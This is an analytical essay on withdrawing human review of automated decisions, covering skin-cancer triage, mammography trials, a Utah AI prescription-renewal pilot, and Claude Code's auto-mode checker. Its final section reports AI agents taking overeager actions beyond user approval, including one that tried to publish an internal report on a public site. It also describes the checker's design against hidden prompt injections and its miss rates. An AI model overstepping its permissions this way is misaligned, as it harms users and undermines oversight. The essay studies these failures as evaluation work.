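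£4,400 is a low price for catching a melanoma, but it is less clearly worth paying to catch a basal cell carcinoma, because the patient will probably come back with it within a year or two. The appointments may matter more than the money, because each could have gone to someone else on the waiting list, and some of those people also have cancer.

The committee also compared DERM with the doctors it would replace. In one study, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for dermatologists working from photographs. In another, it was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw the patient in person. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies. NICE concluded there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive, but noted that neither study had tested whether the two were equivalent. In modest studies, one would expect the intervals to overlap whether the methods were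 equally good or one was a few points worse.

The disagreement about the second read is largely about what to compare the program with. Supporters of autonomous use tend to compare it with a single dermatologist looking at photographs, and the program alone may well be as safe as that. Critics tend to compare it with the program followed by a dermatologist. The program alone misses more cancers than that combination, so the saving has to justify the additional missed cancers.

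NHS England notes that the committee first asked for more research. A resolution panel, which hears complaints that NICE has broken its own procedures, then found that the committee hadn't followed the framework for early assessments. Under that framework, the committee weighs likely benefits against risks that hospitals can manage while evidence comes in. The panel decided that NICE would have recommended the program if the committee had followed the framework, so NICE changed its recommendation from more research to use while evidence is collected.

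NICE's *Recommendations* allow hospitals to use DERM for three years, provided the evidence is being collected. NICE also asks hospitals to monitor DERM's accuracy and add safeguards where necessary, such as having a professional review its decisions. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* calls for data from pathways with and without that review. However, Skin Analytics tells hospitals that the company is responsible for producing the evidence and that individual sites need not take part unless they agree to.

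### Patients with black or brown skin

NICE wants the second read to continue throughout the three years for patients with black or brown skin, because data on them are scarce. At Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions on the two darkest of dermatologists' six skin types had a final diagnosis, and only one was an invasive cancer. DERM referred it, but one case shows very little about sensitivity.

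The company's more recent data also show no missed cancers in this group. NICE accepts that the data suggest equal accuracy, but its committee considered the numbers too small. The condition adds little work, because Skin Analytics estimates that these patients make up 2 to 4% of the total. Keeping the check is sensible when the machine's error rate is unknown and the check takes so little work.

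The company's platform now automatically sends patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician if the program would otherwise discharge them. This safeguard would fail if staff left the skin type blank, unless the platform also sent those patients for review. At Birmingham, staff had not recorded skin type for 63% of the lesions in the study under version A and 35% under version B.

### The dermatologists' association

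The British Association of Dermatologists has been more cautious than NICE. It has been at odds with Skin Analytics since at least December 2022, when it published a letter to which the company replied that it was "extremely disappointed". When NICE's decision came out, the association recommended that "all patients should have some input from a dermatologist" until there was more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*.

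Two months later, the British Association of Dermatologists published *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), in which Rubeta Matin, chair of its AI working group, says the programs have "huge promise". She wants to know whether they can safely reduce the number of referred patients who don't need to be seen. The association asks for clearer regulation, more varied data and training for staff.

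Dermatologists in England have far more work than they can do, which weakens the objection that they have an interest in keeping dermatologists in the pathway. NICE cites a 2021 report of 159 vacant full-time consultant posts and at least ten hospital trusts with no dermatology consultant. The shortage also makes the association's advice hard to follow, because "some input" for every patient takes up dermatologists' scarce time.

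### What has changed since 2025

Hospitals have moved towards autonomous use faster than the published evidence has grown. In December 2025 NHS England released a toolkit for introducing the program, in which it kept its earlier advice on when to move to autonomous use. In its ten-year health plan, the government expects such triage to be standard in dermatology by 2028 to 2029, subject to NICE's approval.

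In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 hospital trusts in the NHS's South East region would start using DERM autonomously that autumn. The company expects this to free 13,500 consultant hours a year and says DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. If that is the negative predictive value, one in 200 discharged patients has skin cancer. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool*, describes an earlier NHS report that put the figure at 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. Such figures are comparable only if DERM and the dermatologists saw patients equally likely to have cancer.

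The largest set of results from a pathway without a second read appeared in the same month. According to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London and her colleagues presented results for 8,391 patients at two hospitals at a conference. Of those asked, 86% agreed to let the program decide. It discharged 31% of patients at one hospital and 25% at the other, and the team estimated that the pathway saved clinicians 2,851 hours.

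That saving is measured against seeing every patient in person, so much of it may come from using photographs rather than from dropping the second read. The summary calls false negatives "rare" but gives no number, and it reports no harm in the follow-up so far. The number of missed cancers would settle most of the argument, but it will be harder to obtain once no dermatologist looks at the discharged cases, because a missed cancer will then be discovered only when the patient returns.

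It is also unclear whether hospitals see patients sooner. Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, compared the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis at 24 NHS trusts before and after the trusts introduced an AI system for sorting skin lesions. They found no consistent improvement, with some trusts getting better and others getting worse.

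NICE's experts had foreseen that dermatologists might not save time, because DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion. A patient whose rash or growth is something else may leave the urgent queue without a diagnosis and join the routine one, so the dermatologist still sees them later. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a health research group in south-east England, modelled costs and found that the effect of dropping the second read also depended on the setting. The return on each pound spent rose from £1.70 to £2.00 in hospitals but fell from £1.10 to £1.00 in family doctors' surgeries.

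The company is extending autonomous assessment beyond hospitals. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) unveiled DERM Zero, which works from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without the magnifying lens or a clinician's review. The company wants to offer it in surgeries and pharmacies. The hospital results may not apply to this product, because the pictures hold less detail and a family doctor has not picked out the suspicious lesions first. A high negative predictive value would also be even weaker evidence of safety there, because fewer of the people tested will have cancer.

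### Three steps in breast screening

Breast screening has more human checking to remove, because in much of Europe two radiologists read every mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements. The trials of AI in screening tested quite different changes, though news reports often describe them all as AI "replacing" radiologists.

| | Who reads a low-risk mammogram | What the study could observe |
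|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, supported by the program | Cancers that appeared after an all-clear |
| Google's NHS study | One radiologist and the program, in a simulation | What the pair would have decided on past mammograms |
| AITIC | Nobody, under the strategy tested | Cancers that ordinary readers found in scans the program had cleared |

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to a pathway in which a program first scored each mammogram for risk. In the second group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these cancers were visible on the mammogram, but the readers missed them.

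There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. They are still good evidence that the new pathway isn't much worse than using two readers.

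A radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, although the trial is often cited in support of letting programs clear mammograms alone. It tested removing the second human check while keeping the first. The program also helped the remaining radiologists, so a hospital that dropped its second readers without giving the first ones that help could not expect the same outcome.

Google's study instead addressed the same question by using mammograms from the NHS to simulate a service in which the program replaced the second radiologist. Simulation is quick and endangers nobody. Because the women's later diagnoses are already known, researchers can see at once which cancers the new arrangement would have missed.

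It is less informative about how people would behave. The first readers made their original decisions believing that a colleague would read the same images, and a radiologist whose only partner is a program may become more or less careful. Whoever settles a disagreement may also give a program's opinion more or less weight than a colleague's. As with MASAI, a person would still see every mammogram.

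### Mammograms that nobody reads

AITIC, a Spanish trial with 31,301 women, is the one that tested removing the human check. The program cleared the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist, and radiologists read the rest with its help. The reading workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers detected rose by 15.2%. Recalls for further tests also rose, by 14.8%. The trial did not show that the increase in the recall rate stayed within its preset limit, so it did not establish non-inferiority on recalls.

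The whole 15.2% gain in cancers detected must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the program's help, and so must the additional recalls. Leaving a scan unread can only lower the number of cancers detected, so the gain does not prove that clearing scans without a reader is safe.

The total number of cancers found doesn't show how many were missed among the unread scans. Suppose ordinary reading finds 100 cancers. A strategy that misses one of these among the unread scans but finds 16 more among the others finds 115 in total, and so does a strategy that misses ten and finds 25 more. In the second case, a hospital would do better to keep the program's help and go on reading the low-risk scans as well. The decision to drop the check should weigh the number of cancers ordinary readers found among the cleared scans against the work of reading those scans.

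AITIC's paired design made it well suited to counting these cancers. Every woman's scan went through both strategies, so the scans that the program cleared also received standard double reading. Differences between the strategies are also much easier to detect when both are tested on the same women than when each is tested on a separate group.

The same design limits what the trial can show about scans that no one reads. If the program cleared a cancer and the ordinary readers found it, the woman was called back and treated, so nobody could observe what would have happened if no one had read her scan. She might have felt a lump eight months later, or the next screening might have found the cancer while it was still small. Those are very different harms, but each would count as one missed detection.

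Interval cancers helped in MASAI, but they don't help here because all the women had both strategies. Neither strategy had detected the cancers that appeared later, and no group of women had only the program's all-clear. A randomized trial could make that comparison if nobody read the low-risk scans in one group, but it would have to be very large because cancers are so rare among those scans.

The ordinary readers could also catch faults that have little to do with the program's accuracy on a normal day. If a new mammography machine had caused the program to make errors, radiologists would have begun finding cancers in scans it had cleared, and the team could have stopped. A hospital that stops reading cleared scans loses this warning unless it still reads a sample of them.

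### Eyes and chests

Machines have been reading images on their own for longer in diabetic eye disease, in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that decides from photographs taken in a family doctor's surgery whether a patient should see an eye specialist. In the trial behind that decision, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, the program detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others.

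A sensitivity of 87% would be alarming for melanoma but is easier to accept here, partly because the damage usually develops over years and people with diabetes should have their eyes examined regularly, so the next photograph can catch a missed case. Many of these people would otherwise have had no examination. However, the program checks for only one disease, so it can miss other eye diseases that a specialist would have noticed.

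A chest X-ray can show dozens of unrelated problems, and a program has to rule out all of them before it can call the image normal. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to issue reports without a radiologist, but only for X-rays that it rates as free of abnormalities with high confidence. In a Danish study published in 2023, Plesner and colleagues estimated that such a program could safely have reported 28% of the normal X-rays on its own, or about 8% of all the X-rays in the study.

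Because so small a share of X-rays skips human review, radiologists save much less time than they would in breast screening. A missed problem is also less likely to be caught later than in eye or skin checks. Patients usually have no further X-ray scheduled, and they can't watch a shadow on their lung for changes as they could a mole they were told was harmless.

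## How many checked cases are enough before the check is dropped

Before an organisation stops checking a machine's all-clears, someone has to decide how many checked cases are enough. In January 2026 Utah let Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, start renewing prescriptions under a contract that required a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. After that, renewals could go to the pharmacy before any doctor had seen them.

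### What happens to a renewal request

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the state and the company signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph, then searches Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, for any more recent prescriptions.

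The chatbot then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has noticed side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses, and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, the program renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew contained 192.

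A request goes to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the answers conflict, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and they can also refer it to one of the company's doctors. In the terms used for DERM, a renewal is an all-clear and a referral is a deferral. The error to worry about is a renewal that a well-informed doctor would have stopped.

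### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Sources give two versions of the threshold. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, relaying a Politico report, puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* repeats this. The signed agreement specifies the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention classes. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also gives 250 patients.

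The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so the first version would require doctors to review at least 2,250 renewals. Under the signed version, a class of drugs that few patients take might get only a handful of reviews.

In the second phase of the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the pharmacy has received it. In the third, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the program must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, so 250 patients is a minimum.

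AP reported in July 2026 that doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal and that Doctronic expected to automate fully soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. The company told Fierce Healthcare that doctors would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement it signed has them checking all cases. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing, so the later phases also depend on Utah granting the single extension it allows.

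### The rule of three

Suppose doctors check 250 renewals and find nothing wrong. If the program errs in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that n of them contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

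n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three.

| Checked cases, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 6,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The actual error rate could be far below the bound. But 250 cases without an error are too few to tell a program that never errs from one that would make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 renewals. Completing Utah's second phase without an error would lower the bound to 0.24%.

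The same arithmetic applies to laboratories. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of software that releases thyroid results at a Beijing hospital. In a five-day trial, the software passed 4,540 results. Two senior technologists examined 151 of these, chosen at random, and found none that they would have held, so the upper bound on the share they would have held is 2%. The software then released 43,224 results in three months of routine use, 2% of which would be about 860. According to the methods section, technologists were to review every result in the trial, which would have brought the bound below 0.1% if they had still found none to hold.

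For DERM's version B, zero recorded cancers among 1,783 proposed discharges would still allow one in about 600, even if the records were complete.

### What the doctors found in Utah

Utah doesn't have a clean record to put into the formula. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

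A second doctor then reviewed the 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This method favors the program, because giving only the doubtful cases a second review can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved.

Even the remaining 3% aren't all errors, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may find that the renewal was fine. But if they all were, 250 reviewed renewals would include seven or eight errors, and the upper bound on the error rate would be between 5 and 6%.

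It makes more sense to count errors by how much harm they could do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, says that the company had rated every reported disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". One could therefore apply the rule of three to serious errors alone. With none in 250 patients, up to 1.2% of renewals could still contain one, and even 1% would be far too many.

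According to the same status report, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. That is weak evidence about the program, because a doctor had approved every renewal before the patient received it.

Doctronic's own doctors judged these cases. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, according to the state's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board. The slides also report that doctors agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. If so, a few disagreements are unavoidable, and somebody has to work out which ones were mistakes.

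### Reviewers who miss errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only a share c, the chance of finding nothing in n cases rises to (1 − c · p)ⁿ, and the upper bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (c · n)

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 250 cases with no error found | Chance of finding nothing if 1.2% of cases are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 70% | 1.7% | 12% |
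| 39% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10% | 12% | 74% |

The third row uses the catch rate of the mammogram readers in Taib's study. A doctor who approves everything has a catch rate of zero, so a clean record gives no information about the program. To interpret the result, an organisation therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate with planted errors during the same period.

The catch rate will be low for some errors, however careful the doctor is. Doctronic's doctors judge a renewal mainly from what the chatbot has gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record leaves out, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a recent pregnancy, and a hospital note saying that a doctor has stopped the drug. If the patient doesn't mention the note, the program and the reviewing doctor will probably make the same mistake.

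It might seem that poor reviewers make it necessary to check more cases before dropping the check. Surprisingly, they don't. By the rule for choosing cases, and leaving wrong overrides aside, the check is worth keeping while its expected benefit, p · c · L, exceeds its cost, k. After n cases with no error found, c · p is at most about 3/n. The check can therefore go once

n > 3 · L / k

The catch rate has dropped out. A reviewer who misses most errors produces a less informative record, but also adds less safety, and the two effects cancel. For instance, if a review costs $5 and catching a harmful renewal averts a loss of $10,000, it takes 6,000 reviews with no error found to justify dropping the check. (Both sums are invented.)

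This shows an organisation whether the review is worth its cost, but not whether the program is safe. If reviewers catch only 10% of errors, 0.5% of renewals could still be wrong after 6,000 such reviews. The remedy is to improve the review by giving reviewers access to the patient's records before anyone considers removing it.

### Later patients and later software

The formula also assumes that later cases resemble the checked ones. The first users of a medical chatbot may be younger or more comfortable with computers than later users, and the state concedes in its memorandum that it doesn't know how these first users differ from other patients. Later patients may also learn from friends which answers get a prescription renewed.

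An average over all drugs can conceal a dangerous group. If 3% of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner, the doctors will have reviewed seven or eight of them. With no errors among eight patients, the upper bound for that group is 31%. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is needed here, because 3/n is too rough for so few cases.)

Several renewals for one patient also provide less information than the same number for different patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the program gets a patient's kidney disease wrong, it may make the same mistake on all three renewals. In the worst case, 250 renewals for 100 patients provide no more information than 100 independent renewals, and the bound is 3%. Counting patients, as the signed agreement does, is therefore better than counting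 prescriptions.

The last assumption is that the software stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that doctors thought it had referred needlessly. These cases make up almost 9% of all requests. If the program renewed them itself, they would account for about one renewal in nine, and the earlier agreement rate would not cover them. The state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and isn't rushing to reduce it.

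In Beijing, too, the limits changed after the audit. Gao and colleagues found some of them too strict and widened them, which raised the share of results released without review from 75.2% to 77.8%. They report the release rate and the time saved for the new version, but no new audit of the released results. The widened limits may well be sound, but the 151 clean cases in the audit came from the old limits.

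A company can change an accepted tool a great deal without facing the scrutiny it faced at the start, which Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, calls "scope creep". Utah's agreement provides for regular updates to the program's safety settings but doesn't require a return to full review after an update. It also lists rates the company must report, such as agreement between doctors and the AI, but doesn't set required levels for them. The state could correct both omissions, since it can impose further safeguards or end the pilot at any time.

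### The dispute in Utah

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the program was live. The board argues that every refill requires a fresh medical assessment, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and new drugs interact with old ones. Without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a refill request may be when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse.

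The state refused the next day, saying a doctor was already reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

In its memorandum, the state argues that the right comparison is with how renewals work now. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait months for an appointment. Researchers have linked 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed.

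These are strong reasons for offering the service but weaker ones for removing the doctor, because a patient who waits an hour for a doctor to approve the chatbot's work still avoids a wait of months. Automation mainly saves the doctor's time. Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, which would pay for about a minute and a half of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. The state also says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet.

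The memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and past records matter most in long-term illness. The state still recommends encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it, partly because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reason is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum gives as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant.

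The state has moved closer to the critics' position on some drugs. It has taken flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list. For three drugs that prevent clots, the memorandum proposes asking about bleeding before each refill and referring any "yes" to a doctor. It also proposes a visit to a doctor at about 90 days and a review twice a year. A scheduled visit is a sensible substitute for reviewing every refill, because the doctor can learn things the chatbot never asked about.

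Doctronic argues that missed renewals do harm and that its program is more thorough than a busy doctor. Oskowitz told Politico that the program makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". No data on renewals could have supported that claim at the time. The company's published evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the program's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. An urgent-care consultation is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug.

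Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* summarises a *New England Journal of Medicine* paper in which Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh doubt both the pilot's legality under federal law and its likely benefit. People stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or a complicated regimen, and automatic renewal solves none of these. Gerke accepts that it may help some patients, but wants clinicians to stay involved because people's health keeps changing. Doctronic attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, which includes being unable to afford it.

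Both sides could be right about different patients. Someone who has taken the same allergy tablet for ten years needs little from a doctor, but someone on a blood thinner may need a lot. Using the same threshold of 250 patients for both doesn't account for this difference.

### Withdrawing the check in stages

An organisation can reduce the risk by removing the check gradually, and by deciding in advance what would make it go back.

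| Stage | Who decides the case | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | A person who doesn't see the machine's answer | How often the machine would have decided differently |
| Review of all cases before release | The machine proposes and a person approves | Which proposals people stop, and why |
| Review of all cases after release | The machine | Whether errors appear once nobody is holding cases back |
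| Review of a random sample | The machine | Whether the error rate is rising |

Utah's three phases correspond to the last three rows. Utah left out silent running, which is the safest stage and gives the cleanest comparison. A clinic could have run the chatbot alongside its ordinary renewals for a few months. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Gao and colleagues did start without patients. They used 503 simulated cases, some with rare forms of interference that a short trial might never include.

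At the sampling stage, the number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. The table shows how likely doctors are to find at least one error in a month by reviewing a 5% sample, if the error rate rises to 1% and they catch 70% of the errors they see.

| Renewals in the month | Renewals reviewed | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 97% |

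A small service should therefore review a fixed number of cases, or all of them. Sampling unevenly also makes sense, for example by reviewing every blood thinner and a small share of the allergy tablets.

The number of errors that triggers a return to full review has to be set before the data come in, because afterwards people can find an excuse for every error. Suppose a service can accept a detectable minor error in 0.2% of renewals but not in 1%, and reviews 500 renewals a month. If it returns to full review whenever it finds three or more errors, it will do so needlessly in about 8% of months when the rate is 0.2%, and will notice a rise to 1% within a month about 87% of the time. If an error could kill someone, a single one should trigger full review.

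Restarting the count after each failure can let a faulty program pass by chance. A program that is wrong in 1.2% of cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error. But if the organisation adjusts the program after each failure and the adjustments don't reduce the error rate, the program has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The organisation should count the failed attempts too, or require a longer run without errors each time.

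After a software change, full review should resume for whatever the change affects. Doctronic hopes to add injectable diabetes and weight-loss drugs, and 250 error-free renewals of other medicines would be little evidence of how well it handles those. When the program itself is updated, engineers can first run the old cases through the new version, so that doctors need to read only the ones where the decision has changed. This works poorly if the update alters the chatbot's questions, since nobody knows how earlier patients would have answered the new ones.

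The patients can change while the software stays the same, for instance if a pharmacy chain starts sending its older customers to the service. A manager can watch for this by comparing each month's ages, drugs and share of referrals with those from the period when doctors reviewed every renewal. If the mix has changed a lot, doctors should go back to reviewing all renewals in the groups that have grown.

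## Replacing the human checker with a second machine

Utah's plan for prescription renewals gradually lets the program decide alone. Another option is to have a second machine check every decision, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a safer alternative for people who had switched off all approval prompts. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise.

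### How the checker decides

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which allow or forbid particular commands. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Shell commands, web requests and nearly everything else go to the checker, another Anthropic model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default).

The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's past and proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision, and the contents because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. The checker was worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve,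 when Anthropic gave it everything. A checker that received only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding evidence can prevent the checker from recognizing invented details. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

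The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, it flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. The same model then reviews the flagged actions more slowly, reasoning in writing, which reduced false alarms to 0.4%. The second stage never sees the actions that the first stage passed, so it can release flagged actions but can't catch missed ones. On 52 real overeager actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%, so more than half of the final misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second had released. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

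By default the checker blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, sending confidential data outside, changing a live system and switching off a safety check. Users can add bans or grant permission in the conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the checker blocks code uploads until the user lifts the ban. Permission has to be more specific than a ban. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of a project) isn't enough unless the user also names the branch, and it normally covers one action. A ban can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

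When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a checker would raise 20 false alarms in about 5,000 reviewed actions. Three false alarms in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because an agent that keeps trying to reach the same server will keep being blocked by the same rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the checker lacks information about the user's systems. Users may therefore get used to approving the prompt that appears after three blocks, even though they would see the same prompt if an agent kept attempting something harmful.

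### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands.

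Anthropic gives the totals, as well as the counts of commands that only the checker stopped (800) and that only a person stopped (six). The other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89.0%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, and the prevalence effect probably contributed, since nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

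If a checker and a person both review every command and either can stop it, together they catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The person adds 0.6 percentage points to the checker's catch rate. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous in ordinary work. People would then have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds each. They would also refuse some harmless commands.

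The testers did worse on the commands that the checker let through, stopping six of 116 (about 5%), compared with 13.6% overall. If the testers and the checker had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and the chance of their stopping six or fewer would have been less than 1%. This calculation treats each command as a separate case. If the testers saw only a handful of different commands, the 116 misses may all involve one or two of them, and the gap would be much weaker evidence.

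### Prompts and plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That low rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 999 in 1,000 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1%. The evidence that people approve commands without examining them comes from the planted commands.

When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of them. This isn't a catch rate either, because a plan contains more to object to than a single command, and sending it back is an ordinary way to edit it. Still, it suggests that people exercise judgement when they are asked once, in words they understand, about what they want done. With permission prompts, by contrast, they face technical questions dozens of times a day.

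A person could therefore check the agent's plan instead of its commands, but a plan seldom covers what the agent will do when a step fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish, which a person approving the original plan would have had no reason to foresee.

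### How far the comparison goes

Anthropic was testing its own product, so it would be valuable for outsiders to repeat the test. The testers weren't working on their own code, and had nothing to lose and no memory of what a folder contained. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the checker's rules describe that kind of danger best.

A habitual click is also a weak form of human check. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment compares the checker with what most people do, and many people don't even click for every action. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that exempted some shell commands from approval, and a quarter of interactive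 sessions started with the approval prompts switched off. In those cases, an automated checker replaces little or no human check.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was graded by a language model. If that model misses the same kinds of harm as the checker, it will not count the harmful actions that the checker let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is.

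Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools, accepts that the checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation.

### Independent tests and harder cases

The first outside test of auto mode produced a far worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the limits, such as how much the agent could delete. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that went too far.

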